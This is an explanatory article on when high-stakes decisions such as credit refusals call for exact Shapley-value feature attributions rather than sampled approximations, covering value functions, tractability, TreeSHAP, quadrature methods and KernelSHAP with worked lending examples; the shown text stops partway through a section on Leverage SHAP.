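# When high-stakes decisions should use exact feature attribution rather than fast approximations

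## What a feature attribution computes and what "exact" means

A feature attribution splits a model's output for one case among the model's inputs, giving each input a number for the size and direction of its contribution. Developers use attributions to look for mistakes in a model, and US lenders can use them to choose the principal reasons they must give a refused applicant in an adverse action notice. An attribution is exact if it is calculated in full from a stated definition. The full calculation is often very long, so much of the software in use estimates the result instead, with some error.

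### Readable models and post hoc explanations

A model here is a formula or procedure that a computer has fitted to past records. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how a bank builds one. The bank starts with records of earlier customers, which contain facts known when each customer applied, such as the length of their credit history, and show whether the customer later defaulted. The facts known at application are the model's inputs, or features. The bank fits a function that turns these features into a probability of default, picks a threshold, and refuses applicants whose predicted probability is above it, although in practice a person may also influence the decision.

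Banks usually fit such models on the log-odds scale. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of default, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Linear models, scorecards, additive models and short decision trees are intrinsically interpretable because their form shows how each input affects the output. In a linear model, f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d, each input acts through a single coefficient. A scorecard works similarly, awarding points for each item on an application. An additive model replaces each straight line with a curve but still gives every input a separate term. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone.

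Large neural networks do badly by that standard, and so do tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that these models perform too many operations for anyone to trace the role of one input by inspecting the parameters. People who want to explain such a model use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Most feature attributions are post hoc.

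For an additive model, the attribution takes one subtraction per input. Nair and colleagues compare a declined applicant with an approved one, and each input's contribution is its curve's value for the declined applicant minus the curve's value for the approved one. In a linear model, a contribution of "coefficient times value" also implicitly compares the applicant with someone whose value is zero, even though it uses only the applicant's own value.

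### The value function and the reference

Attribution becomes difficult when inputs interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a lender that has refused an applicant with a short credit history, high utilization (use of a large share of the available credit), a delinquency (a missed or late payment) and several recent inquiries by other lenders. The short history and the high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on the file. It is not obvious how much of the 4 to attribute to the short history.

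Computing a feature attribution first requires a rule for what output to assign the model when only some of its inputs are known. This rule is the value function, written v(S), where S is the set of known inputs. The model does not provide this rule because it can only score a complete application. The missing values have to come from some case or set of cases. This is the reference, which the literature also calls the baseline or background.

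Take as the reference an approved profile with none of the four problems. For each set S, the lender builds a hybrid application with the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference's values for the rest, and runs the model on it. In symbols, v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest), where x is the applicant and x′ the reference. Four inputs make 16 possible sets. Measured from the reference's own score, their values are:

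| Applicant's values used for | neither delinquency nor inquiries | delinquency | inquiries | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither history nor utilization | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| history only | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| utilization only | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| history and utilization | 4 | 7 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The bottom right cell is the whole gap between the applicant and the reference, 9.5, and this is the quantity to divide.

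One alternative value function averages the model's output over many reference cases instead of using a single profile. Another averages only over cases that match the applicant on the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that these two averages agree only when the inputs are statistically independent.

### The Shapley value

The usual way to divide the gap comes from game theory. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. The company knows what it would earn with every possible group of staff and must decide how to share out the profit. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each employee the average of what they add to the groups they could join. Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes this value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".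 For a model, the inputs replace the employees and v(S) replaces the profit.

Write N for the full set of inputs and d for their number. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of i, which is the change in the output when i is added to S. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs are added one at a time in random order. So the Shapley value is the average marginal contribution of i over all orders in which the inputs can be added.

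The applicant's four inputs can arrive in 24 orders. Take the order history, delinquency, utilization, inquiries. The short history arrives first and changes nothing, the delinquency adds 3, the utilization completes the harmful pair and adds 4, and the inquiries add 2.5. Had the utilization come before the history, the history would have brought the 4. Each of the two comes after the other in exactly half of the orders, so each adds 4 in 12 orders and nothing in the other 12:

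- short history: (12 × 4 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 2
- high utilization: (12 × 4 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 2
- delinquency: 3 in every order, so 3
- recent inquiries: 2.5 in every order, so 2.5

The four values sum to 2 + 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. The subset formula gives the same value for the short history, which makes a difference only when it joins a set that already contains the utilization. The four such sets have weights 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which sum to 1/2, so the short history's value is half of 4, or 2.

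The argument for averaging over orders, rather than giving the 4 to whichever input looks worse, is based on four axioms, which are conditions a fair division should meet.

- **Efficiency.** The contributions add up to the whole gap: Σφᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set.
- **Symmetry.** Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same number. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
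- **Dummy.** An input that never makes a difference gets zero. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- **Linearity.** If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs: φᵢ(αv + βu) = αφᵢ(v) + βφᵢ(u).

Lists of the axioms vary a little. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* has three, because its version of efficiency already contains the dummy condition.

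Shapley proved that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms for every value function. The applicant's table can be used to illustrate the proof, because it is the sum of three simpler value functions. The first is worth 4 when history and utilization are both in S, the second is worth 3 when delinquency is in S, and the third is worth 2.5 when inquiries are in S. In the first function, delinquency and inquiries never matter, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. History and utilization are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to 4, so each gets 2. The second function's 3 goes entirely to delinquency and the third's 2.5 to inquiries, and linearity lets us add the shares from all three functions. Sarpong and Commey outline the general proof, which breaks any value function into pieces of this sort and so shows that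 the axioms determine every feature's share.

The theorem also has versions for models. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's 2017 version was the starting point for SHAP, the family of methods and software that explains model outputs with Shapley values. It requires that the attributions add up to the output, that an input equal to its reference value get zero, and that an input's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every set. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) derives uniqueness from a longer list of requirements, which adds a symmetry condition and restricts the last requirement. All these versions take the value function as given.

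### Three questions behind the word "exact"

A lender who calls the figures 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 exact might mean that they equal what the definition gives. The applicant might think it means that the definition answers the question they had in mind, or that the model is right about them. Computation can settle only whether the figures match the definition.

An attribution is exact when the computed number equals its definition. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation ε-exact for a value function v if the computed value φ̂ᵢ(v) lies within a tolerance ε of the true φᵢ(v) for every input i. The gap between the two values is the estimation error, and setting ε to zero gives exact Shapley values. The guarantee doesn't cover computer rounding or, more importantly in practice, the error from using a finite set of reference cases in place of a whole population. For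 example, a lender can compute exact values against 100 approved customers, but these are only estimates of the values against all approved customers. The lender can call them exact only if the definition names those 100 customers as the reference.

To see estimation error in the example, suppose a program draws ten orders at random instead of going through all 24, and the history comes after the utilization in seven of them. The program reports 2.8 for the history and 1.2 for the utilization. The values for delinquency and inquiries are still correct, and the total is still 9.5, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual attributions are right.

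**Does the definition suit the question?** Suppose the utilization entry is a mistake, and the applicant wants to know how much correcting it would help. Shanklin and colleagues point out that correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, since the history raises them only in combination with that entry. The entry's exact Shapley value is 2, because it measures the entry's share of their joint effect. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give another practical question: whether earning more would be enough to get the loan. An attribution of the present score does not answer that either.

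The definition of an exact value also includes the reference. If the lender compares the applicant with an approved customer who also has high utilization, the exact value for history rises to 4 and utilization's falls to 0. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with a model that multiplies two inputs, and they consider each answer valid for its own comparison.

Exact values also depend on which scale of the output is being explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that the most important input, and even the sign of a contribution, can depend on whether one explains a model's probability, its log-odds or its yes-or-no decision. Suppose the lender in our example refuses any applicant whose log-odds exceed the reference's by more than 6, and let the value function be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. According to the table, a refusal then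 requires both history and utilization plus at least one of the other two inputs. The exact values become 5/12 each for history and utilization and 1/12 each for delinquency and inquiries, so delinquency, which ranked first on the log-odds scale, now ties for last.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that Shapley's uniqueness result loses its meaning for models because there are many possible value functions. Chen and colleagues take the milder view that each variant still satisfies the axioms for its own value function, and that confusion arises when people read the axioms as statements about the model itself. The milder view seems right, though it concedes most of Sundararajan and Najmi's point. The theorem determines a unique attribution for a given value function, but it provides no basis for choosing that function.

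Shanklin and colleagues draw a similar distinction in the study of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Two tests of faithfulness may give different results because they measure the same thing with different errors, which better measurement will reconcile, or because they measure different things. They rewrote eight published tests in a common form and traced the differences to what each test is meant to measure, so only an argument about the purpose of the explanation can resolve them.

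An exact attribution describes the model accurately, even if the model is wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model explains only 35% of the variance, but its exact attributions against a single reference patient are easy to compute. Each is the input's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two patients on that input. Seven of the ten inputs have a coefficient of zero, so their attributions are exactly zero. This doesn't show that those seven measurements have no bearing on diabetes, only that the model doesn't use them. Similarly, the 2.5 for recent inquiries reflects the effect of inquiries in the lender's model. If the model penalizes inquiries too heavily, the exact attribution will include the excess penalty, which is useful to someone checking the model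 but does little for the applicant.

### Why exact values are often out of reach

The number of subsets doubles with every input added. Four inputs have 16 subsets, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Each subset requires at least one run of the model. If the value function averages over 1,000 reference cases, each subset requires 1,000 runs, so explaining a single decision by a model with twenty inputs takes about a billion. Sarpong and Commey consider exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond about twenty inputs. The structure of some kinds of model makes it possible to compute the exact values without a run for every subset. For other models, the practical choice is an approximation.

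## When exact attributions can be computed

Brute force runs the model on every subset of the inputs. Six inputs have only 64 subsets, but thirty have about 1.07 billion. For a lender that averages over 100 reference cases and whose model scores a million applications a second, explaining one decision takes less than a hundredth of a second with six inputs, under two minutes with twenty, and about 30 hours with thirty. A computer twice as fast can handle only one more input in the same time, so computing exact values for a model with more inputs requires some pattern in v(S) that makes most of the runs unnecessary. Whether such a pattern exists depends on the model, the value function and the scale of the output.

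### What makes the computation easy or hard

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Many attribution problems are NP-hard or #P-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem, and finding one would disprove the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP.

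Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when a model's inputs are statistically independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected value, which is its average output over the reference distribution. Each can be computed from the other with polynomial extra work.

One direction is short. The attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the expected value, so subtracting them from the output gives the expected value. For the other direction, let V_k be the sum of v(S) over all sets S of size k. Shapley weights depend only on the size of a set, so these sums are enough. Now fix each of n inputs at the applicant's value with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise draw it from the reference distribution. The inputs in a particular set of size k are the fixed ones with probability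 zᵏ/(1 + z)ⁿ. The model's expected value under this scheme, multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ, is therefore

V₀ + zV₁ + z²V₂ + … + zⁿVₙ.

Computing the expected value for n + 1 choices of z gives n + 1 linear equations, and solving them gives the sums. To find the attribution of one input, the procedure runs over the other inputs twice, once with that input set to the applicant's value and once with it drawn from the reference.

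When features are independent, exact attribution is tractable for linear models, decision trees and sums of trees, because their expected values are easy to compute. It is #P-hard for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, because the expected value of the predicted probability is hard to compute. A logistic regression computes the log-odds as a linear function of the inputs and converts them to a probability with an S-shaped curve. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that a fast method for averaging that probability could also count the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a known hard problem.

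Attributing the log-odds of the same model is trivial, as it is for any linear model. Each input changes the log-odds by the same amount whichever inputs came before, so there is no need to average over different orders. An input's effect on the probability does depend on the order. A one-unit increase in the log-odds raises the probability from 50% to 73% if the other inputs have brought the log-odds to 0, but only from 95% to 98% if they have brought them to 3. However, the hardness result describes how the computation grows with the number of inputs, and brute force can easily compute exact attributions for the probability of a logistic regression with ten inputs.

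Real inputs are seldom independent, and then the choice of value function matters too. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared the single-reference value function with the two kinds of average, which they call interventional (over all the reference cases) and conditional (over only the cases that match the applicant on the known inputs). With a set of recorded cases as the reference, their results and those of Van den Broeck and colleagues come to this:

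| Output to explain | Single reference | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, decision tree or summed score of a tree ensemble | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Class chosen by a tree ensemble | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | hard | hard | hard |

In the interventional version, every subset of features uses the same reference cases, so an algorithm can process the cases one at a time. In the conditional version, the cases depend on the subset, which alone makes the problem #P-hard, even for a model that returns the value of one input.

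The second row matters to lenders because the decision to refuse a loan is a class. The proof uses a standard hard problem, deciding whether any setting of some yes-or-no inputs meets all of m conditions. It builds one tree per condition, which votes 1 if the setting meets that condition and an extra input is switched on, and adds m − 1 trees that always vote 0. The majority vote is therefore 1 only if the extra input is on and all m conditions hold. This gives the extra input a Shapley value above zero exactly when some setting meets every condition, so a fast way to compute that value would also solve the hard problem. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives an algorithm that goes through every combination of one path from each tree, which is feasible only for a handful of trees. A lender with a large tree ensemble can get exact Shapley values for the log-odds it produces,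 but has no generally fast way to get them for the yes-or-no decision.

### How TreeSHAP works

TreeSHAP is the standard exact method for tree ensembles. Each decision tree sends an application through a series of splits to a leaf that holds an output, and the ensemble adds up these outputs. By the linearity axiom, a feature's attribution for the ensemble is the sum of its attributions for the trees, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately.

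*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the algorithm with a value function now called path-dependent. This function sends an application down its own branch when a split uses a known input, and down both branches when the input is unknown, weighting each branch by the share of training records that went that way.

Suppose the lender trained a tree on 100 records, of which 50 have a short history, 50 have high utilization and 40 have both. The tree splits on history first and then, for short histories, on utilization. The leaf for a short history with high utilization adds 4 to the log-odds, and the other leaves add nothing. TreeSHAP proceeds as follows for an applicant with both problems.

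1. It gives each input on the path to a leaf two factors. The factor for "known" is 1 if the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. The factor for "unknown" is the share of training records that took the branch. On the path to the leaf worth 4, history has the factors 1 and 0.5, and utilization has 1 and 0.8, because 40 of the 50 short histories have high utilization.
2. The leaf's part of v(S) is its output times one factor for each input on the path. With nothing known, this is 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. It is 3.2 with only the history known, 2 with only the utilization known, and 4 with both.
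3. The algorithm does not store the subsets one by one. It keeps one running weight for each subset size and updates these weights at every split on the way down. At the leaf it removes one input at a time from the weights, which gives that input's share.
4. It adds up the shares over all leaves and trees.

Here the history gets ½ × [(3.2 − 1.6) + (4 − 2)] = 1.8 and the utilization gets ½ × [(2 − 1.6) + (4 − 3.2)] = 0.6. They add up to 2.4, the difference between 4 and 1.6.

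The third step saves time because only the inputs on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's part of v(S). For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, and M inputs, the running time falls from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to T × L × D². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares TreeSHAP with methods that estimate Shapley values from a random sample of subsets. On a kidney disease dataset with 333 inputs, sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to reduce the random variation to 1% of the tenth-largest attribution. TreeSHAP gives identical results on repeated runs because it uses no random sampling.

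Identical results may still not be the values a lender wants. If the lender builds the same tree with the splits in the other order, utilization first, every applicant gets the same score as before, but the path-dependent values swap, to 0.6 for the history and 1.8 for the utilization. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed two such trees, which compute the same function but differ in their top-ranked input for a substantial share of cases. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair in which one input's attribution is positive for one tree and negative for the other.

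The interventional version of TreeSHAP avoids this. It replaces the training shares with reference cases, so the factor for "unknown" is 1 or 0 depending on which branch the reference case takes. It computes the attributions against each case and averages them. With the 100 training records as the reference, history and utilization get 1.2 each, whichever split comes first. The conditional value function also gives 1.2 each in this example, so the path-dependent values match neither of the usual definitions. Filom and colleagues proved that path-dependent values need not approach either definition, however large the dataset.

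Lundberg and colleagues presented the path-dependent rule as an estimate of the conditional average. Van den Broeck and colleagues concluded from their hardness result that no correction could make the algorithm compute that average in polynomial time, unless problems believed to be hard can also be solved in polynomial time. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is exact only for its own rule, which depends on how the training software arranged the splits. The interventional version is better for a decision that someone may contest, because its values depend only on the model's outputs and a reference that the lender can name.

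The computation time for the interventional version grows in proportion to the number of reference cases, so users are tempted to keep the reference set small. For ensembles of symmetric trees, which apply the same split across each level, Filom and colleagues give a formula that avoids this trade-off between speed and the size of the reference set. The software uses the whole training set to compute a table of values for every leaf once, then looks up the entries for each new applicant.

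### Models whose subset values are products

TreeSHAP relies on the fact that each leaf's contribution to v(S) is a product with one factor per input. QuadraSHAP, the method of Mohammadi and colleagues, uses the same product structure in a wider class of models, including logistic regression on the odds scale. The log-odds are a sum, so the odds are a product to which each input contributes one factor.

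Write uⱼ for the factor by which input j multiplies the output, relative to the reference. Then v(S) is the product of the factors of the inputs in S. The Shapley value averages over random orders, and one way to draw a random order is to give each input an arrival time between 0 and 1. If input i arrives at time t, each other input has already arrived with probability t. Its expected factor at that moment is 1 − t + tuⱼ, and by independence the expected product is the product of these terms. Averaging over t gives

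φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − t + tuⱼ) dt.

A single integral replaces the sum over subsets. Suppose one input doubles the odds and another triples them, raising the output from 1 to 6. The first input's value is (2 − 1) × ∫₀¹(1 + 2t)dt = 2 and the second's is (3 − 1) × ∫₀¹(1 + t)dt = 3, which add up to the total increase of 5.

Quadrature computes an integral as a weighted sum of the function's values at a few chosen points (nodes). The function here is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1, where d is the number of inputs. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with m nodes is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1, so d/2 nodes, rounded up, are enough. In the example with two inputs, one node at t = ½ gives both values exactly. With twenty inputs, using ten nodes avoids enumerating about a million subsets.

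Using fewer nodes leaves some error, but the user can limit it in advance. Mohammadi and colleagues derive a bound on the error from the factors alone, and it shrinks geometrically as the number of nodes grows. The program uses the smallest number of nodes that brings the bound below the user's tolerance, or the number needed for an exact result if no smaller number qualifies. In tests on four kinds of model with 1,000 inputs, exactness required 500 nodes, while a tolerance of one millionth required a median of 4 to 43, depending on the kind of model. The bound is conservative, since 14 nodes would have met that tolerance in every case.

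Their largest run explained a Cox model that used 396,065 measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, to predict the survival of patients with a type of brain tumour. Against a reference of 30 patients, the exact computation used 198,033 quadrature nodes and took about 311 seconds per patient on one graphics processor. With a tolerance of one millionth, the computation used 41 to 53 nodes and took 0.36 seconds, and every attribution was within 0.0000002 of the exact one. Neither time includes constructing the quadrature rule.

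The run is impressive as computation, but it was necessary only because of the scale chosen for the model's output. A Cox model is linear in the logarithm of the hazard, so each exact attribution on that scale takes one multiplication. The same is true for the log-odds of a logistic regression. Exact attributions for its odds can feasibly be computed by quadrature, but computing them for its probability is #P-hard. Ease of computation is a poor reason to choose a scale, because the ranking of the inputs can differ between them.

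### Grouping inputs

Brute force becomes feasible for any model if the inputs are grouped. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records with 15 fields and sorted the fields into six blocks: revolving credit, delinquency, age of the credit file, recent credit seeking, instalment debt and public records. Grouping reduces the number of subsets from 32,768 to 64, so comparing an applicant with one reference takes 64 model runs, and comparing an applicant with 50 references takes 3,200.

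Grouping also avoids some impossible records. Utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so a record that combines the applicant's utilization with the reference's balance and limit is inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing the three fields together, but combining fields from different blocks may still produce an implausible record.

A group's Shapley value is not always the sum of its members' values. In the lender's yes-or-no decision described earlier, a refusal required history, utilization and at least one of delinquency and inquiries, and the exact values were 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12 respectively. If delinquency and inquiries are treated as one group, there are three players and a refusal requires all of them, so each gets 1/3. The group's value is twice the sum of its members' values, 1/6, and the values of history and utilization each fall by 1/12.

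The discrepancy comes from effects that involve three or more inputs. An effect that requires two inputs is split equally between them, so a group's share equals the sum of its members' shares whether the inputs are in the same group or different ones. When an effect requires three inputs and two of them are in one group, that group gets half of the effect, but its members would have received two thirds individually. Trees with several levels of splits produce many such effects. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a lender cannot in general get group values by adding up TreeSHAP values for single fields, and has to run the calculation on the groups themselves.

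### Neural networks

The general results for neural networks are discouraging, but they concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers routinely handle large instances of NP-hard problems. Similar techniques have begun to help with attribution for small networks.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses tools developed to prove that a network's output stays within limits. The algorithm starts with all subsets in one batch and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on an input's marginal contribution across the batch. It then splits the batch into subsets that contain another input and subsets that do not, and repeats the calculation on each part. The weighted limits add up to an interval that must contain the Shapley value. If the network behaves linearly within a batch,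 the two limits coincide and the batch needs no further splitting.

On standard tabular datasets with 100 reference cases, an optimized brute-force program ran out of memory beyond about 2²⁰ subsets. The new algorithm found exact values for up to 2²⁵ subsets in about five minutes. On a dataset with 60 inputs, it did not find exact values within the ten-minute limit but narrowed each value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. It failed on three other datasets with fewer than 60 inputs. On an image divided into 64 squares, which has 2⁶⁴ subsets, it found the exact values in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant over large batches of subsets.

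Intervals may be enough for a high-stakes decision. If the interval for delinquency lies entirely above the interval for inquiries, delinquency certainly ranks above inquiries, even though neither value is known exactly.

Another approach replaces the network with a surrogate model whose structure makes exact Shapley values easier to compute. The method in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) computes exact values for such a surrogate with far fewer evaluations than brute force. These values describe the original network only as accurately as the surrogate matches it.

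### Language models with random output

A language model usually draws its answer at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers and v(S) is no longer a fixed number. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined which Shapley axioms still hold when this happens. Their inputs are parts of a prompt, such as the symptoms in a patient description. They define a subset's value by measuring how similar in meaning the model's answer to the shortened prompt is to its answer to the full prompt.

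The Shapley formula uses each subset's value several times. If the program samples the model again each time, efficiency fails. With two symptoms, a and b, the formula for a contains +½v({a}) and the formula for b contains −½v({a}). If the first draw of v({a}) is 0.7 and the second is 0.6, these terms don't cancel and the total is off by 0.05. Averaging several draws reduces the error but does not remove it.

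Caching one answer per subset restores all the axioms, because the cached answers form a fixed value function. It also cuts the number of calls for ten symptoms from 10,240 to 1,024. The result is exact for those cached answers, but a second run may cache different ones. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random to users than it is. Defining v(S) as the average over all the answers the model might give would also make it fixed, but a program can only estimate that average from a finite number of draws, so the attributions would contain estimation error.

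The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on prompts with four to ten symptoms. The cached values were closer to the uncached ones than those from two shortcuts that need less computation, but the uncached values are themselves random, so they are an unreliable reference. The number of calls still doubles with each part added to the prompt. At one call per second, a prompt with ten parts takes 17 minutes and one with twenty takes 12 days.

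## How the fast approximations work

Many models have too many inputs for brute force and no structure that an exact method can use, so their attributions must be approximated. Most approximations only need to run the model on hybrid applications, which mix the applicant's values with the reference's. Some estimate the Shapley value and get closer to it with more runs. Others compute a score that is defined differently and takes less computation. The two results differ even for the refused applicant, whose exact values are 2 for the short history, 2 for the high utilization, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the recent inquiries.

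### Sampling random orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the inputs, so the simplest estimate, called permutation sampling, is an average over some of them.

1. The program draws an order at random and starts from the reference.
2. It switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, in that order, and runs the model after each switch.
3. It records each change in the output as the contribution of the input it has just switched.
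4. It repeats this for M orders and averages each input's contributions.

With d inputs, each order takes d − 1 new runs, because every order starts at the same reference and ends at the same application.

The changes within one order add up to the whole gap between the applicant and the reference, so the averages do too. An input that the model ignores changes nothing in any order and gets exactly zero. Linearity also holds, as long as the program uses the same orders for every value function. Symmetry, however, fails. History and utilization make the same difference to every set, but the earlier sample of ten orders gave them 2.8 and 1.2. Their attributions are equal only on average over many runs.

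In *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) also found that when estimated Shapley values set the price of training records, two identical records could get different prices. They proposed weaker axioms for estimates, which let the values of equal items differ by up to a tolerance and require all the conditions to hold at once with a stated probability.

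The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled. In each order the history gets either 0 or 4, so the standard deviation of its estimate is 2 with one order, 0.2 with 100 and 0.02 with 10,000. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so sampling remains feasible when there are too many inputs for brute force.

A simple improvement is to run each order backwards as well. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) explains that pairing multiplies the variance by one plus the correlation between the two contributions, so it helps when one contribution tends to be high where the other is low. History comes before utilization in one order of each pair and after it in the other, so a single pair gives the exact values, 2 and 2. In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved that one pair is always enough if no effect involves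 more than two inputs.

The lender's yes-or-no decision does not meet that condition, since a refusal requires history, utilization and at least one of the other two inputs. When the inputs are added in the order history, utilization, delinquency, inquiries, delinquency triggers the refusal. In the reverse order, history does. This pair gives ½ each to history and delinquency and nothing to utilization. The exact values are 5/12 each for history and utilization and 1/12 for delinquency. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) warns that pairing does not guarantee a gain. Pairing can even waste runs, because if an input matters only when it is added in the middle, the reversed order repeats the same number.

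Some programs draw separate orders for each input. They need about twice as many runs, and the contributions no longer add up to the correct total, but they can spend more runs on the inputs whose contributions vary most. Chen and colleagues found that programs that allocated runs this way had the lowest error on a model with 280 inputs, while a paired version of KernelSHAP did best on models with 10 and 79. They suspected this was because many of the large model's inputs had little effect. When they added 100 useless inputs to the smallest dataset, the adaptive programs lost the least accuracy.

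When the estimates add up to the wrong total, a program can correct them by splitting the difference equally among the inputs. This never moves the estimates as a whole further from the exact values, but it gives an unused input a share of the correction, so the estimates no longer satisfy the dummy axiom.

### KernelSHAP

In permutation sampling, each run of the model helps to estimate only two inputs: the one the program has just switched and the one it switches next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every run for all the inputs at once. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are also the solution of a regression. Among all additive functions φ₀ + Σφᵢ, where the sum runs over the inputs in S, they give the one that minimizes

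Σ k(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σφᵢ]², with k(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)].

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The weight k(S), called the kernel, is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match both exactly, which makes the attributions add up to the whole gap. With four inputs, the kernel is 1/4 for sets of one or three inputs and 1/8 for pairs. Solving the regression over all these sets gives attributions of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, even though the fit is poor for some sets. It predicts 2 for the history alone, where the true value is 0.

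The full regression needs every subset, so KernelSHAP samples subsets with probabilities proportional to the kernel, runs the model on them, and solves the regression on that sample. The attributions still sum to the exact total, and linearity still holds if the program reuses the same subsets, but an input the model doesn't use may get a nonzero value.

Suppose the only inputs are history, utilization and a postcode that the model ignores, and the whole gap of 4 comes from the harmful pair. The program happens to draw {history, postcode} and {utilization, postcode}, and the model returns 0 for both. The regression must satisfy three equations: history plus postcode is 0, utilization plus postcode is 0, and all three sum to 4. The only solution is 4 for history, 4 for utilization and −4 for the postcode.

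Adding the complement of each set, {utilization} and {history}, changes the solution to 2, 2 and 0, the exact values. Paired sampling is standard in the SHAP software. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that pairing makes both KernelSHAP and permutation sampling exact when no effect involves more than two inputs. With larger interactions, permutation sampling still gives the exact value for an input whose effect never depends on the others, because that input makes the same contribution in every order. Mayer and Wüthrich showed that KernelSHAP may not, even with pairing, and they prefer permutation sampling for that reason.

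Some samples leave the regression without a unique solution, so the estimator is not strictly unbiased at any sample size. Researchers found that the bias was negligible in a test with four inputs, and they proved that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as in permutation sampling. Their formula for the spread of the estimates was accurate with as few as 256 sampled sets.

An ordinary KernelSHAP run does not show how much its results vary from run to run. Boetius and colleagues measured this spread by repeating KernelSHAP 100 times, which took two to six minutes on each of three datasets.

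### Better samples and richer fits

KernelSHAP chooses subsets by a rule of thumb. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which instead samples subsets by leverage score, a measure of how strongly one observation can affect the solution of a regression. They proved that a subset's leverage score in this regression is one divided by the number of subsets of its size, so every size should get an equal share of the sample. With twenty inputs, KernelSHAP takes about 30% of its subsets from the two extreme sizes (one input and all but one) and 3% from size ten, while Leverage SHAP takes 5% from each size.

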